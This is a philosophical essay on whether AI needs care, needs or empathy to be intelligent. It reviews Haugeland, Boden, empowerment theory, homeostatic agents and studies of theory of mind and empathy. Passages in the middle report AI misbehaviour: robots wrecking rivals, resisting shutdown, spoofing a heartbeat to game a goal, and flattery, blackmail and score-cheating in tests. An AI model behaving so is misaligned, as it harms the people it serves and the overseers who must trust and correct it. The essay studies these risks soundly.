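The philosopher John Haugeland argued in 1979 that a machine cannot understand language if it has nothing at stake, meaning that no outcome is good or bad for it. Margaret Boden, another philosopher of AI, argued in 2018 that such a machine has no motives of its own. A machine might understand language without wanting anything, so an answer to one argument may not answer the other.

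### Haugeland on understanding

People mostly remember Haugeland's essay, *Understanding Natural Language*, for the remark that "the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn". Lemelin (2025), in *Haugeland's understanding*, and a set of course notes, Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI*, explain the reasoning behind it, which goes roughly like this:

1. To understand a text, one has to understand what it is about.
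2. Most texts, including ordinary conversation, are partly about things like guilt, pride and embarrassment, which affect how people see themselves.
3. Only a being that cares who it is, as something that lasts through time, can understand these.
4. Computers have no such self, and nothing matters to them.
5. So computers cannot understand most texts.

Haugeland illustrates this with a story about a friend whose pet rat followed her around campus. When a dog frightened the rat, it ran so far up her trouser leg that any movement might have crushed it. She sheepishly let down her jeans and pulled it out, and passers-by applauded. German has several words for "sheepish", some suggesting stupidity and others bashfulness. Haugeland thought a translator could choose the right one only by appreciating the woman's embarrassment, which requires a sense of self.

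But the translator only has to know that she was embarrassed, and a language model can learn about embarrassment from text, as it can about stuffy classrooms. People can also reason about emotions they have never felt. Someone who has never been jealous can follow *Othello* and explain why the handkerchief matters.

Haugeland proposed a sensible test of understanding, which checks whether a text enables a candidate to answer the same questions it would enable competent people to answer. He said understanding also involves fitting each piece of behaviour into a consistent pattern, using common sense, and keeping track of the whole situation. Lemelin defends Haugeland but grants that today's language models appear to do all three. Given one of Haugeland's test sentences, "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet", ChatGPT correctly interpreted "it" as the raincoat and gave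 a reasonable explanation.

In defence, Lemelin argues that caring transforms the other three abilities rather than adding a fourth, so that reading by someone who cares is a different ability from a machine's processing of text, even when the results match. He rejects the common comparison with birds and aeroplanes, which both fly, though by different means. Following Martin Heidegger, he argues that things show up as the things they are only for a being whose whole way of making sense of the world could collapse, and that language models are not such beings.

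This argument may be right about some deep kind of understanding. But if matching human results never counts as understanding, a machine could translate novels, teach law and explain jokes as well as people do and still understand nothing. The argument would then not rule out human-level machine intelligence.

One part of the account does concern an ability. Haugeland's example of someone who cares is a scientist who gives up an entire framework because it no longer works, at the risk of losing a professional identity with it. Researchers could test whether a machine ever abandons a failing framework. But having something at stake may not help, since the scientist with the most to lose is often the slowest to give a framework up, and a machine with no reputation might do so more easily. Haugeland also didn't claim that machines must always lack a self, writing only that they lack personality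 "at present".

### Boden on motives

Boden, in *Robot says*, an essay for the magazine Aeon, describes AI systems as things "for which nothing matters". She adapted it from a talk at Cambridge, *The Margaret Boden Lecture 2018*. Her argument has four steps:

1. What people care about rests on their needs.
2. People adopt goals only in relation to those needs.
3. Only living organisms have needs.
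4. So computers care about nothing and have no real goals.

Boden took her list of needs from the psychologist Abraham Maslow. It runs from food and shelter through safety, love and esteem to self-fulfilment. Needs explain why people have their goals. A man queuing for a rye loaf may be hungry, or he may want to impress a guest with his sandwiches, test the bread for poison or put it in a still life. Boden argued that a computer's goals always come from some person's goals, and that the computer doesn't mind whether it achieves them.

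This argument sets no limit on how clever a machine can be. According to the essay's subtitle, what stands in the way of all-powerful AI "isn't a lack of smarts". A reader could accept all four steps and still expect a machine to do everything a lawyer does, as long as someone tells it to.

The third step is the weakest. Boden based it on the claim that needs belong to systems that exist on their own account, as organisms do and artefacts don't. The blogger Rhys Taylor, in *lack of goals is a symptom of the problem, not the cause* (2018), asked on what grounds she could say this of every future AI. A commenter added that people's goals also come from outside, because our genes gave us hunger and we didn't choose to feel it "any more than a Sidewinder missile chose to seek heat".

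The comment is a good answer to the idea that a goal cannot be one's own if it came from somewhere else, but it doesn't make the missile equivalent to a hungry person. Prolonged hunger harms the person, whereas the missile doesn't benefit from hitting its target and is destroyed when it does. Boden was right that today's machines differ from organisms in this way. That doesn't rule out building a machine with needs, which some researchers want to do because they think it would make machines more intelligent.

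### Care as the size of one's goals

Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues (2022), in *Biology, Buddhism, and AI*, call care the driver of intelligence. Their group includes the biologist Michael Levin, who studies problem-solving in cells and tissues, and they wanted definitions that would apply to any agent, whatever its material:

- Stress is the gap between the current state and the optimal one.
- Care is concern to relieve stress.
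- Intelligence is the degree of capacity to identify and seek that relief.

A bacterium has no brain, but it is under stress in this sense when it is short of sugar. It cares to the extent that it works to make up the shortage, and it is intelligent to the extent that it can do so when conditions change.

To compare very different agents, Doctor and colleagues use what they call a cognitive light cone. In physics, an event's future light cone contains every place and time that a flash of light from it could reach. An agent's cognitive light cone contains everything it can care about, in the sense of having it as a goal. A bacterium's cone covers little more than the sugar around it. A dog's is larger, but a dog probably cannot care about something that will happen 100 miles away in two months. People can work for things that will happen after they die. The cone is different from the range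 of states an agent can physically reach. A woman may care about a brother in prison abroad whom she cannot help, and she could easily reach the next street without caring about anything in it.

An agent can widen its cone by treating the stress of others as something to relieve. Someone looking after a child must notice and predict more than someone looking after only herself. Doctor and colleagues therefore expect care and intelligence to increase each other. They propose the Buddhist bodhisattva's vow to seek awakening for the sake of all sentient life as a design principle for AI.

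Caring about more things plausibly gives an agent more reason to learn. But these definitions don't support the claim that AI lacks care. By these definitions, a thermostat cares a little, because it closes a gap between the actual temperature and the set one, and an AI agent that works on a program until the program passes its tests cares more. Doctor and colleagues accept this kind of continuity and reject any sharp line between things that have minds and things that don't.

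Measuring intelligence by the size of an agent's goals also has a problem. A person who wants to end all war but has no idea how to begin has an enormous cone. Someone could give a program the goal of keeping the climate stable for two centuries without making the program any more intelligent. Doctor and colleagues could reply that a goal counts only if the agent can work towards it effectively. But then the cone partly measures competence, so it is unsurprising that competent agents have large cones.

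### From mortality to keeping one's options open

Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, start from stakes in a stronger sense. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, who has long argued that feelings arise from the regulation of the body, is one of them. Their argument runs as follows:

1. An agent in the physical world is part of that world, so events can damage the parts it uses to sense, decide and act. It is vulnerable.
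2. Unless it makes an effort, it drifts towards states from which it cannot recover. It is mortal.
3. To survive, it therefore needs homeostasis, which means keeping its inner states within safe limits.
4. In an unpredictable world, the best way to keep this up for a long time is to have many possible futures under one's control. The measure of this is called empowerment.
5. Keeping futures open requires knowing what causes what, and such knowledge carries over to new situations better than habits that suit a single task. So the agent learns to generalise.
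6. Other agents can open up or close off one's futures, so it pays to keep them safe and capable. The agent may come to treat reliable partners almost as parts of itself, and so to care for them.

Empowerment has an exact definition. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the idea, defines it as the channel capacity from an agent's actions to what its sensors register later. In symbols,

$$E = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S'),$$

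where $A$ is the action, $S'$ is the later sensor state, and $I$ is the number of bits of information that the action carries about that state. The maximum is over all the ways in which the agent could distribute its choices. The formula measures how much the agent could affect, whether or not it ever does so.

Without chance or noise, $E = \log_2 n$, where $n$ is the number of states the agent can reach. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) includes a short proof. The information $I$ equals the uncertainty about the outcome minus the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. In a deterministic world, the action settles the outcome, so the second term is zero. The uncertainty about which of the $n$ states will occur is at most $\log_2 n$ bits, and the agent reaches this maximum by picking one action that leads to each state and choosing among those actions with equal probability.

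Suppose a robot stands in a hall with four doors, each leading to a different room.

| Robot's condition | States it can reach | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 4 | log₂ 4 = 2 bits |
| Damaged steering, two doors out of reach | 2 | log₂ 2 = 1 bit |
| Permanently broken | 1 | log₂ 1 = 0 bits |

The last row is a terminal state, where nothing the robot does makes any difference, so the robot's empowerment is zero. A robot that seeks empowerment will therefore try to avoid terminal states, even if no one programs it to fear them. Empowerment also counts only the states that the robot's sensors can distinguish. If two of the four rooms look the same, the undamaged robot has only $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58, bits of empowerment.

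How far ahead the robot looks affects whether it prefers a room with a charger. If it looks only one move ahead, it has no reason to prefer that room, but over a thousand moves, most of its possible futures may begin there. Looking further ahead takes much more computation. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) notes that the number of action sequences grows exponentially with their length. With four actions to choose from, there are over a trillion sequences of 20 moves, so any practical agent has to sample or approximate.

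Empowerment is also an imperfect stand-in for having something at stake. It counts options regardless of how good they are, so a choice among four dull books scores the same as a choice among four careers. A prisoner in chains has almost no empowerment, even if he is healthy. A patient with a fever does better by staying in bed than by keeping every option open for the afternoon. Measuring empowerment over a longer period solves the patient's case, but it still scores the books and the careers the same.

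The fifth step of the argument fails to show that intelligence requires mortality. It gives a reason why a mortal agent would learn to generalise, but other pressures could have the same effect. Developers get language models to generalise by training them on a huge variety of text and tasks, and the models don't have to stay alive to learn. Christov-Moore and colleagues reply that current systems remain brittle in open-ended settings, such as disaster response. That may be a good reason to try their method for robots, but it doesn't show that no other method would work.

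### Where care for others can drop out

The sixth step, from looking after oneself to looking after others, can fail even in a simple case. If a second robot in the hall blocks two of the four doors, the first robot's empowerment falls to 1 bit. If the first robot wrecks the second, it has 2 bits and the second has none. A robot that maximises its own empowerment would therefore wreck the other, unless it expected to lose more later.

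Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that agents may gain options by restricting others, but say that this is "frequently maladaptive" because cooperation gives everyone more options in the long run. That is often true among rough equals who need each other, but less so when one agent is much stronger or can easily replace its partners. For example, a farmer has good reason to keep his cattle healthy, but only until he sends them to slaughter. Christov-Moore and colleagues also admit that a machine with a drive to persist might resist shutdown.

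Concern for one agent's options can also harm another agent. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) found that, on simulated grids, an AI assistant that learns to help its user can leave a bystander with less empowerment than before.

In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) tested whether self-maintenance leads to helping. In their simplest simulation, two agents each had an energy level that was either high or low. At every step, a high level had a 10% chance of dropping to low, where it stayed until the agent got food. One agent, the possessor, controlled the food and could either eat it or pass it to its partner. The run ended if either agent stayed low for ten steps in a row.

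The possessor learned by trial and error and was rewarded whenever its "drive" fell. Drive was a number, about 0.05 when the possessor's own energy was high and about 3 when it was low. Yoshida and Man repeated the training 20 times, but the possessor rarely shared, and the runs got no longer with training. Letting it see its partner's energy level made no difference. It shared only when Yoshida and Man included half of the partner's drive in its own, which amounts to building in concern for the partner.

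This setting made selfishness easy, because the partner could do nothing in return. In another of their simulations, both agents had a reason to help, because at every step each had a 1 in 2,000 chance of an accident that left it unable to move until the other fed it. They still helped each other only when their drives were linked. But the accidents were rare, and the agents regulated their energy instead of maximising empowerment, so more far-sighted agents might have learned to help without linked drives.

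The results also bear on Doctor and colleagues' suggestion that an agent can extend its care just by using the sensors that monitor its own state to monitor others' states too. The possessor had information about its partner's state but did not act on it. For care to extend to the partner, the partner's state has to be part of the problem the agent is trying to solve.

Christov-Moore and colleagues know of this result and cite a more hopeful one, in which a simulated agent gave up some of its own freedom of action so that a pet could move about more. Nobody had given the agent the goal of helping, but it did so when the researchers included the pet's states among those it was trying to keep varied, so here too the other's situation was already part of what the agent valued. Self-maintenance may make care for others possible, but it did not produce such care by itself in either experiment.

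### Do machines with something to lose learn better?

There is some evidence that vulnerability can help a machine learn. In *Need is All You Need*, Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) trained a neural network to recognise handwritten digits, which in turn altered how fast the network learned. They then kept changing which label went with which kind of image. This vulnerable network adapted better than one without this feature, and its advantage was greatest when the labels changed fastest.

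This result is useful for the theory because it links exposure to consequences with flexibility. But the benefit may have come from the change in learning speed, and an engineer can program a network to learn faster when conditions change without giving it anything to lose. The task, relabelling digits, was also far narrower than the range of things people learn.

Chen and Chen (2026), in *Synthetic Linguistic Agency*, built a more elaborate agent that ages and dies. It starts with 350 points of health, which can only go down, and the same event does up to twice as much damage near the end of its life as at the beginning. In each encounter, a partner makes a request in either polite or businesslike language. The agent can answer and appeal for protection, answer and propose an exchange, refuse but still appeal for protection, or refuse in silence. Answering takes the most health and silence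 takes none, but the agent does not age during an encounter if its partner agrees to protect it.

Chen and Chen first put two separate groups of 200 agents through 60 encounters, in which the agents learned which kinds of reply worked with which kinds of request. They then compared agents that used everything they had learned with versions that ignored the partner's identity and the style of the request. Using the extra information lengthened the rest of an agent's life by about 1.4 encounters in one group and 1.6 in the other, a gain of 5% to 6%. The agents that used it answered fewer requests, but more of their answers were the kind that suited the partner.

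Chen and Chen tested what mortality contributed by restoring some agents to their earlier health after every encounter and keeping others at constant health. Both kinds pursued an external score that rewarded protection and penalized speaking. The survival advantage necessarily disappeared, because damage no longer carried over. But the agents kept matching their replies to the requests, and this still improved the scores of those whose health was restored.

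So a score could replace survival as the reason to choose words well. The agents had first learned while they were mortal, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would have learned if they couldn't die. However, they predicted a partner's response by counting which replies had won protection in similar encounters, and that calculation didn't include the agent's own health.

These agents may also have had nothing to lose, because Chen and Chen saved a copy of each adult agent and ran several different futures from it. People who could be restored from a copy would worry much less about death. Christov-Moore and colleagues would say that a state is terminal if the agent cannot get out of it by itself, even if someone outside could restore the agent. That works as a technical definition, but Boden would hardly have accepted that a number called "health" gives a program a need. Nobody has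 a test that would settle who is right, and the experiments can only show how the number affects behaviour.

### Capable but indifferent

Boden thought indifference would make machines harmless in one respect. Asked whether robots would take over, she said they "certainly won't want to", according to her New York Times obituary, *Margaret Boden, Philosopher of Artificial Intelligence, Dies at 88* (2025). But a program can reach a goal without wanting it in her sense. For example, a chess program can win without caring about winning.

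The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence and final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, can vary independently. More or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. The argument is that working out how to achieve something is a different job from deciding what to achieve. For example, if a programmer reverses the scoring in a chess program, the same search that used to find the best moves will find the worst ones.

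Bostrom's best-known example is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that makes paperclips with great intelligence and no regard for anything else. The philosopher B. Scot Rousse, a colleague of Christov-Moore, uses it in *AI's Indifferent Intelligence* (2026) to illustrate what is wrong with intelligence without care. Such a machine can work out how to do almost anything but cannot ask whether it is worth doing. Rousse sees human intelligence as grounded in what people care about.

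If the paperclip maximiser is possible, though, something can be very intelligent without caring in Rousse's sense, so caring is not part of what intelligence is. Someone could object that it isn't possible, because a really intelligent machine would see that paperclips are pointless. That objection needs an argument that the ability to find means to an end also gives a machine particular ends. Reversing the chess program's scoring suggests that it doesn't, at least in simple cases.

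The thesis concerns what is possible, not which goals the machines people build are likely to have. It also does not show that an intelligent agent could do without goals. Something has to make the agent prefer one outcome to another, as Ma and Narayanan's definition of intelligence also requires, and the question is whether that something has to be a need.

Thirst makes an animal search for water and keep searching, even if the first stream is dry, until it has drunk. Training can make a machine persist in a similar way. Developers reward a model for completing tasks, which changes its settings so that it tends to keep trying until the task is done. This tendency remains after the rewards stop. The model isn't harmed if it fails, but it may be just as persistent as if it were.

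AI agents built on language models now often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. When they run into errors, they try something else. Persisting through so many setbacks therefore doesn't require a creature with needs. The mathematician David Spivak thinks that computers don't care about anything, but he accepts that they can pursue a goal doggedly if people set them to it. In *Who cares about a computation?* (2026), he compares intelligence to electric current and care to the voltage that drives it. On this analogy, a computer could have a great deal of intelligence while the care that drives it comes from elsewhere.

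In Spivak's experience, language models do poor work unless he keeps checking on them. Other users have had better results, but he gives an example of what might go wrong. Suppose someone puts a computer in charge of a patient and defines success as detecting a heartbeat. The computer could meet this definition by installing a device that plays the sound of a heartbeat, while the patient dies. A person who cared about the patient would see at once that detecting a heartbeat no longer showed that the patient was alive.

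The danger is real because people can rarely write down everything they want, but needs alone would not remove it. Teachers have needs and feelings, yet some still teach to the test. Protecting the patient takes concern for the patient, or at least a reliable disposition to check whether the patient is alive. Developers can train a model to make such checks, though they may not foresee every case that calls for one.

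Spivak also notices that when he abandons a piece of work, it keeps bothering him until he returns to it, whereas the computer returns only if he calls it. A timer could restart the program every morning, but it would not determine whether the work was still worth doing. Finishing a long job shows that an agent can stick to a goal, but not that it can choose a good one or recognize when to drop it.

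## Whether machines can have empathy, and whether intelligence needs it

"Empathy" covers several things that usually go together in people. Suppose a man on a station platform learns by phone that his mother has died. A pickpocket sees at a glance that he is too upset to watch his bag, and steals it. A teenager nearby feels a wave of grief and hurries away because she can't bear it. A guard wrongly thinks the man has missed his train and feels no distress, but finds him a seat, brings him water and stays with him.

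The pickpocket has cognitive empathy, which means working out what another person feels or thinks. The teenager has affective empathy, which means feeling something of what the other person feels. The guard has concern for others. Tagesson and Stenseke (2024), in *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, hold that AI already has some cognitive empathy but accept that it is reasonable to doubt whether it has the other two.

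People who say a chatbot's empathy isn't real usually mean that it feels nothing or doesn't care. *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) recommends giving up the search for one true definition of empathy and asking which abilities a particular use requires. For instance, a program that flags angry emails only has to recognise anger.

### Working out what people think

Psychologists call the ability to attribute beliefs, wishes and feelings to others "theory of mind". In the best-known test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. The child taking the test has to say where Sally will look for it. The right answer is the basket, because Sally doesn't know that Anne moved the marble. Most children get this right from about the age of four. Harder versions ask what one character thinks another character believes.

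In 2024, Strachan and colleagues found that GPT-4 did as well as or better than people on most of a large set of such tests, as Bakshi (2026) recounts in *What General Intelligence Requires*. It did worse only at spotting a faux pas, which later work attributed to excessive caution about committing to an answer. But small changes to a test could make language models fail. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes how Tomer Ullman altered standard stories in 2023 so that a character's belief changed, and GPT-3.5 often failed to account for this.

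Developers have since trained models to reason step by step before they answer. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, gave several of these models the old tests and some new ones. All passed the basic Sally–Anne stories, and only Grok-3-mini made any mistakes on the harder version. The models also did almost perfectly on stories about lies, jokes and double bluffs. In one of the few they got wrong, a boy cleaning the kitchen spills flour everywhere, and his father walks in and says how clean everything is. Claude and Grok-3-mini raised sarcasm as a possibility in their reasoning, but concluded the father hadn't seen the mess yet.

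De Haan and colleagues then wrote new stories based on Ullman's changes, because his own versions might have been in the models' training data. In one story, Jake puts toys in a box, closes it and labels it "nike shoes". With its reasoning switched off, Claude answered that Jake would believe the box contained shoes. When the researchers asked why, it corrected itself and pointed out that Jake had packed the box. The table shows the scores. Each story was worth up to one point, and a model got half a point for an answer that was partly correct or that it later corrected.

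| Model | Ten of the altered stories | Four that may require picturing the scene |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, with reasoning | 10 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 9 | 0 |
| Grok-3-mini | 9 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 8.5 | 1 |
| Claude, without reasoning | 7 | 0 |

In one of the four stories Claude got wrong, Adu leaves a flower on a chest. While he is out, Lin moves it to a suitcase. Claude called this a "classic false belief task" and answered that Adu would look on the chest. That would be right if Lin had shut the flower inside the suitcase, but if it is lying on top, Adu will see it when he walks in.

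De Haan and colleagues suspect that the models fail because they cannot picture the room. *Understanding Large Language Models* also points out that a model that learns only from text has never seen a transparent bag. But GPT-5 and Claude learned from images as well, so a lack of visual experience can't be the whole explanation. They may have recognised a familiar puzzle and given its usual answer. Researchers could check by adding a sentence to the puzzle saying that Adu can see the top of the suitcase from the door. A model that then answered correctly would have understood Adu's mind well enough and misjudged only what Adu could see.

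Fourteen stories are too few to give a precise score, and newer models may do better. The results still weaken the objection that models merely repeat memorised answers, since the models answered most of the altered stories correctly. De Haan and colleagues attribute the improvement to models finding the right solution more reliably, and doubt that the models have acquired a new kind of social reasoning.

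A much larger set of tests, *CogToM* (2026), has more than 8,000 questions across 46 types of task. It compares models' results with the ages at which children master each ability and with how far adults agree on the answers. The comparison suggests that models and people find different things hard. That matters because a test designed for people may not measure the same ability in a machine, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns. A child who passes the Sally–Anne test can probably also tell when a playmate is looking in the wrong place for a toy. Psychologists know this from watching children, and they would need to watch machines in a similar range of situations before concluding the same about them.

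Tests of emotional intelligence raise a similar problem. In 2025 the psychologist Katja Schlegel and two colleagues gave six language models five standard tests. The models averaged 81%, while people who took the tests while they were being developed averaged 56%. In a typical question, a man's colleague has stolen his idea and is getting the credit, and the test asks what the man should do. The correct answer is to talk to his superior, and one of the wrong answers is to silently resent the colleague.

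Many people who know the right answer would still lose their temper in the meeting. A model probably wouldn't, so in that respect its score may predict its behavior better than a person's does. But the question also makes the problem easier, because it identifies who stole the idea and leaves out everything irrelevant. In a real office, the man might say nothing about the theft, and a good manager would have to notice that he had stopped speaking in meetings.

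If cognitive empathy means working out what people think and feel, machines have a good deal of it, at least when they are given the facts in writing. This definition doesn't require them to feel anything themselves.

### How people rate a machine's sympathy

Someone can know that a person is sad and still not find words that comfort them. Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) ran four experiments with 556 people to see whether AI can find such words, reported in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*. Participants read short accounts of good and bad experiences, each with a reply by ChatGPT and a reply by a person, and rated how compassionate each reply was from 1 to 5.

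In the first experiment, 54 participants rated the replies without knowing who had written them. ChatGPT averaged 4.08 and the human writers 3.50, even though the researchers had chosen the best five of ten writers. The effect size, d, which compares the gap between two averages with how much people's scores vary, was 0.73. Psychologists usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large.

Another experiment, with 247 participants, compared ChatGPT's replies with those of crisis helpline volunteers. Labels showing the source cut ChatGPT's lead by about half, from 0.83 points to 0.38. Participants judged ChatGPT's reply the better of the two 74% of the time without labels and 62% with them.

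The helpline volunteers were at a disadvantage because they were trained to talk to callers, but the experiment had them write to a stranger who would never answer. The raters were also judging replies to someone else's troubles, and a reply can look kind to an onlooker but miss what the person in trouble needed to hear.

Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, ran nine studies in which 6,282 participants described an emotional situation from their own lives and received a reply labelled as coming from a person or an AI. An AI had written all the replies, but people rated them as more empathic and supportive when the label said "human". In one of the studies, with 725 participants, the effect size was 0.34. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated that study with a different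 AI model and 272 participants, and found an effect size of 0.47.

The label mattered most for replies that expressed shared feeling or care. Zhao found no clear difference in how well people thought they had been understood. One would expect both results if people accept that a machine can work out what they feel but doubt that it shares the feeling or cares.

The two sets of experiments are compatible. Ovsyannikova and colleagues compared AI replies with human ones, and the AI's were better written on average. Rubin and colleagues kept the writer the same and changed only the label, and people preferred to think that a person had written to them. According to BFHU's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* (2025), an article about the research, some were willing to wait days or weeks for a human reply when a chatbot would have answered at once.

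In three of the studies in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants imagined themselves in various situations and chose whether to receive a reply from a person or an AI. They chose a person 57%, 58% and 62% of the time, yet gave higher ratings to the AI replies they received. The difference was about 0.9 points on a seven-point scale when students had written the human replies, but only about 0.2 points when the researchers used human replies selected for quality. Much of the AI's advantage therefore depends on the quality of the human replies.

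None of these ratings measures what the writer of a reply feels. In the studies by Rubin and colleagues, an AI wrote every reply, so the ratings changed with the label because readers' beliefs about the writer had changed. A professional who has never met a grieving family may also write them a better letter of condolence than a heartbroken friend does. High ratings show that a machine can write what people find comforting, which is useful, but they don't show whether it has affective empathy or concern for anyone.

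### Whether empathy has to cost something

The psychologist Anat Perry, who worked on the studies with Rubin, thinks that readers are right to value a machine's sympathy less. Perry made the case in *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy* (2023), and it goes roughly like this:

1. Empathy takes time and emotional effort, and people have a limited supply of both.
2. So someone who spends them on a friend shows that the friend matters.
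3. An AI spends neither, and would say much the same to anybody.
4. So its sympathy doesn't show that the person matters to it.

*Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) treats empathy as a sign of closeness and future commitment. A friend who sits up all night with someone after a divorce will probably also help with the move. A message that took no effort is a much weaker sign of future help, which may explain why people feel cheated when they learn that a friend's kind email came from a chatbot.

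Tagesson and Stenseke reply that empathy can be genuine without being scarce. They cite an experiment in which people who learned that empathy is unlimited became more empathic and more willing to hug someone from another group. Nobody who received such a hug would think it less genuine after learning that the other person believed empathy was unlimited. They also imagine an AI that puts one person above everyone else. Its sympathy would be selective, as a friend's is, even if it took no effort.

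Wenger and colleagues' results support part of each side. The more effort people thought had gone into a reply, the more empathic they found it, especially if a human wrote it. That supports Perry's view that effort matters to people. But participants also thought the AI replies had taken more effort than the human ones, even though they knew which were which. They seem to have judged effort by how carefully a reply was worded, which is no longer a reliable sign of effort.

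The argument is most convincing as an account of how we can tell that someone cares. Sacrifice can show caring, because people rarely give up a night's sleep for someone who means nothing to them, but it isn't the caring itself. A nurse who finds kindness easy doesn't care less than a colleague who finds it exhausting.

Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues (2024) argue in *In praise of empathic AI* that feeling understood and less alone is a real benefit, and that a chatbot can provide it without getting tired or favouring its own group. They deliberately leave aside whether the machine has empathy. Their argument is a good reason to consider using such systems, but it doesn't answer someone who denies that the empathy is real, because people could benefit from feeling understood even if the machine had no empathy.

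They also see a risk in unlimited sympathy. A chatbot might reassure a man who is exploiting his girlfriend that his feelings are valid, whereas a friend who cared about either of them would tell him to stop.

### Emotion without character

Whether a machine feels anything along with the person it comforts depends partly on what happens inside it. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (Zare, 2026) discusses a study of Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 by Sofroniew and colleagues. They found patterns of internal activity that correspond to emotion concepts, with similar patterns for similar emotions. Changing the strength of these patterns changed how often the model flattered users, resorted to blackmail in tests, or cheated to get a high score.

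Zare follows Sofroniew and colleagues in calling these "functional emotions", meaning states that affect behaviour somewhat as emotions do, with no assumption that the model feels them. But Zare argues that a model with functional emotions still lacks character, in the sense of stable emotional dispositions of its own. For that it would need three more things:

- **Stakes.** Something must affect the system's ability to keep going, as in the homeostatic theories of care. A model can ignore a sentence that describes a flat battery, but a robot can't ignore the flat battery.
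- **Continuity.** Past events must change how the system judges new ones. Being able to look them up in a log is not enough.
- **A self-model.** The system must connect its history and its lasting values to itself.

A model can write a warm thank-you note, for example, but it generally doesn't go on feeling obliged to the person who helped it.

Zare also raises a simpler explanation of the emotion patterns. Human writing is full of fear, anger and joy, so a model that predicts text needs to represent these emotions whether or not it has any. A calm novelist can let a character's terror shape every sentence of a chapter. To tell the two explanations apart, Zare proposes giving an AI agent a budget that really runs out, such as a limit on how often it may use its tools, and comparing its behaviour with that of an agent that only reads about such a limit. If only the real shortage reorganised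 the agent's plans, its internal states would be tracking its own situation.

Affective empathy would need a different test. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the model tracks the current speaker's emotion and the other speaker's separately, but recognising a user's grief is still cognitive empathy. For a functional version of affective empathy, the user's grief would have to put the model into a similar state that then affected how it handled unrelated tasks. Even that wouldn't settle whether the model felt grief.

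Affective empathy doesn't seem to require character in Zare's sense, since the teenager on the platform may have forgotten the man by evening. Character matters more for concern for others, which has to last even when the other person is displeased. Suppose a user is about to put their savings into a hopeless business and wants encouragement. A model that explains the problem, even after the user gets annoyed, is at least acting as concern would require, whereas one that praises the plan is pursuing the user's approval. Developers can test for this behaviour without knowing whether anything matters to the model.

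### People with less of one kind of empathy

If general intelligence depended on affective empathy, people with little of it should reason badly. The obvious case to examine is psychopathy, a group of traits that includes callousness, manipulation and impulsiveness. Psychologists mostly report that people with these traits have reduced affective empathy and concern for others, but a largely intact ability to work out what others think. The traits are at most weakly correlated with intelligence test scores.

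Psychopathic people may still have some affective empathy, however. In 2013 Harma Meffert and colleagues scanned the brains of 18 psychopathic offenders and 26 other people while they watched films of hands touching affectionately, hurting each other or pushing each other away. Brain regions that respond when people have these experiences themselves were less active in the offenders. But when the researchers asked everyone to feel with the people in the films, the difference shrank markedly. The offenders seem to have had some capacity to share feelings that they didn't use spontaneously. So psychopathy shows that people can reason well with much less affective empathy than usual, but not that anyone has developed normally with none.

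In autism, by contrast, researchers mostly report difficulties with cognitive empathy. In 1985 Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith gave the Sally–Anne test to 20 autistic children, and 16 of them failed it. Of 14 children with Down's syndrome, 12 passed, although they had lower average scores on tests of general mental ability. Children who do better on other mental tasks can therefore be worse at understanding false beliefs.

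This doesn't mean that autistic people lack empathy. Many are strongly affected by other people's distress and want to help. When researchers find reduced affective empathy, they often attribute it to difficulty identifying one's own feelings, which is common in autism but far from universal. Many autistic adults also pass the Sally–Anne test, though some still find it hard to pick up hints in a fast conversation.

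The sociologist Damian Milton, who is autistic, argues that the misunderstanding is mutual, because non-autistic people are often bad at reading autistic people too. If so, part of what looks like a general ability to understand minds is familiarity with people like oneself. This gives testers reason to be cautious about machines as well, since a model trained mostly on what people write may be worse at understanding people who don't express themselves readily in writing.

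Many autistic people are excellent mathematicians or programmers, and a machine might likewise be very good at such work but often misread people. It would still fall short of human level on the full range of cognitive tasks, many of which are social. A teacher has to work out what a pupil has misunderstood, and a negotiator has to guess what the other side will accept. Dietrich, Fields and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?*, add that an AI working in a team must recognise when it needs help with a problem and know its colleagues well enough to ask the right one.

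Human-level social competence therefore requires cognitive empathy, whether a machine gets it by quick intuition or by careful reasoning. Affective empathy often prompts people to notice and respond to distress, but it looks dispensable, since the guard on the platform helped without it. It can also drive people away, as it did the teenager.

Concern for others is harder to do without. A machine doesn't need it to predict or persuade people, which a swindler can do well. But some jobs consist largely of looking after people who can't check what is being done for them, such as small children or patients with dementia. For those jobs, a machine would need at least a dependable disposition to act for the person's good, even when nobody is watching, as well as the ability to recognize when someone is frightened.

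## Sharing, cooperation and the rearing of children

Caring for small children takes intelligence, and some researchers think it also helped to produce human intelligence. Others give more credit to teamwork or to the habit of passing on what one has learned. People sometimes argue from these theories that human intelligence came from sharing, that machines share nothing, and that machines will therefore not become as intelligent as people.

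Sharing can mean several things. If a baker gives her neighbour half a loaf, she has less bread left, but if she teaches him the recipe, they can both bake. If they open a bakery together, they share a goal, and each has to keep track of what the other is doing and help when something goes wrong. A machine might be good at one kind of sharing and bad at another.

### How sharing could have made people clever

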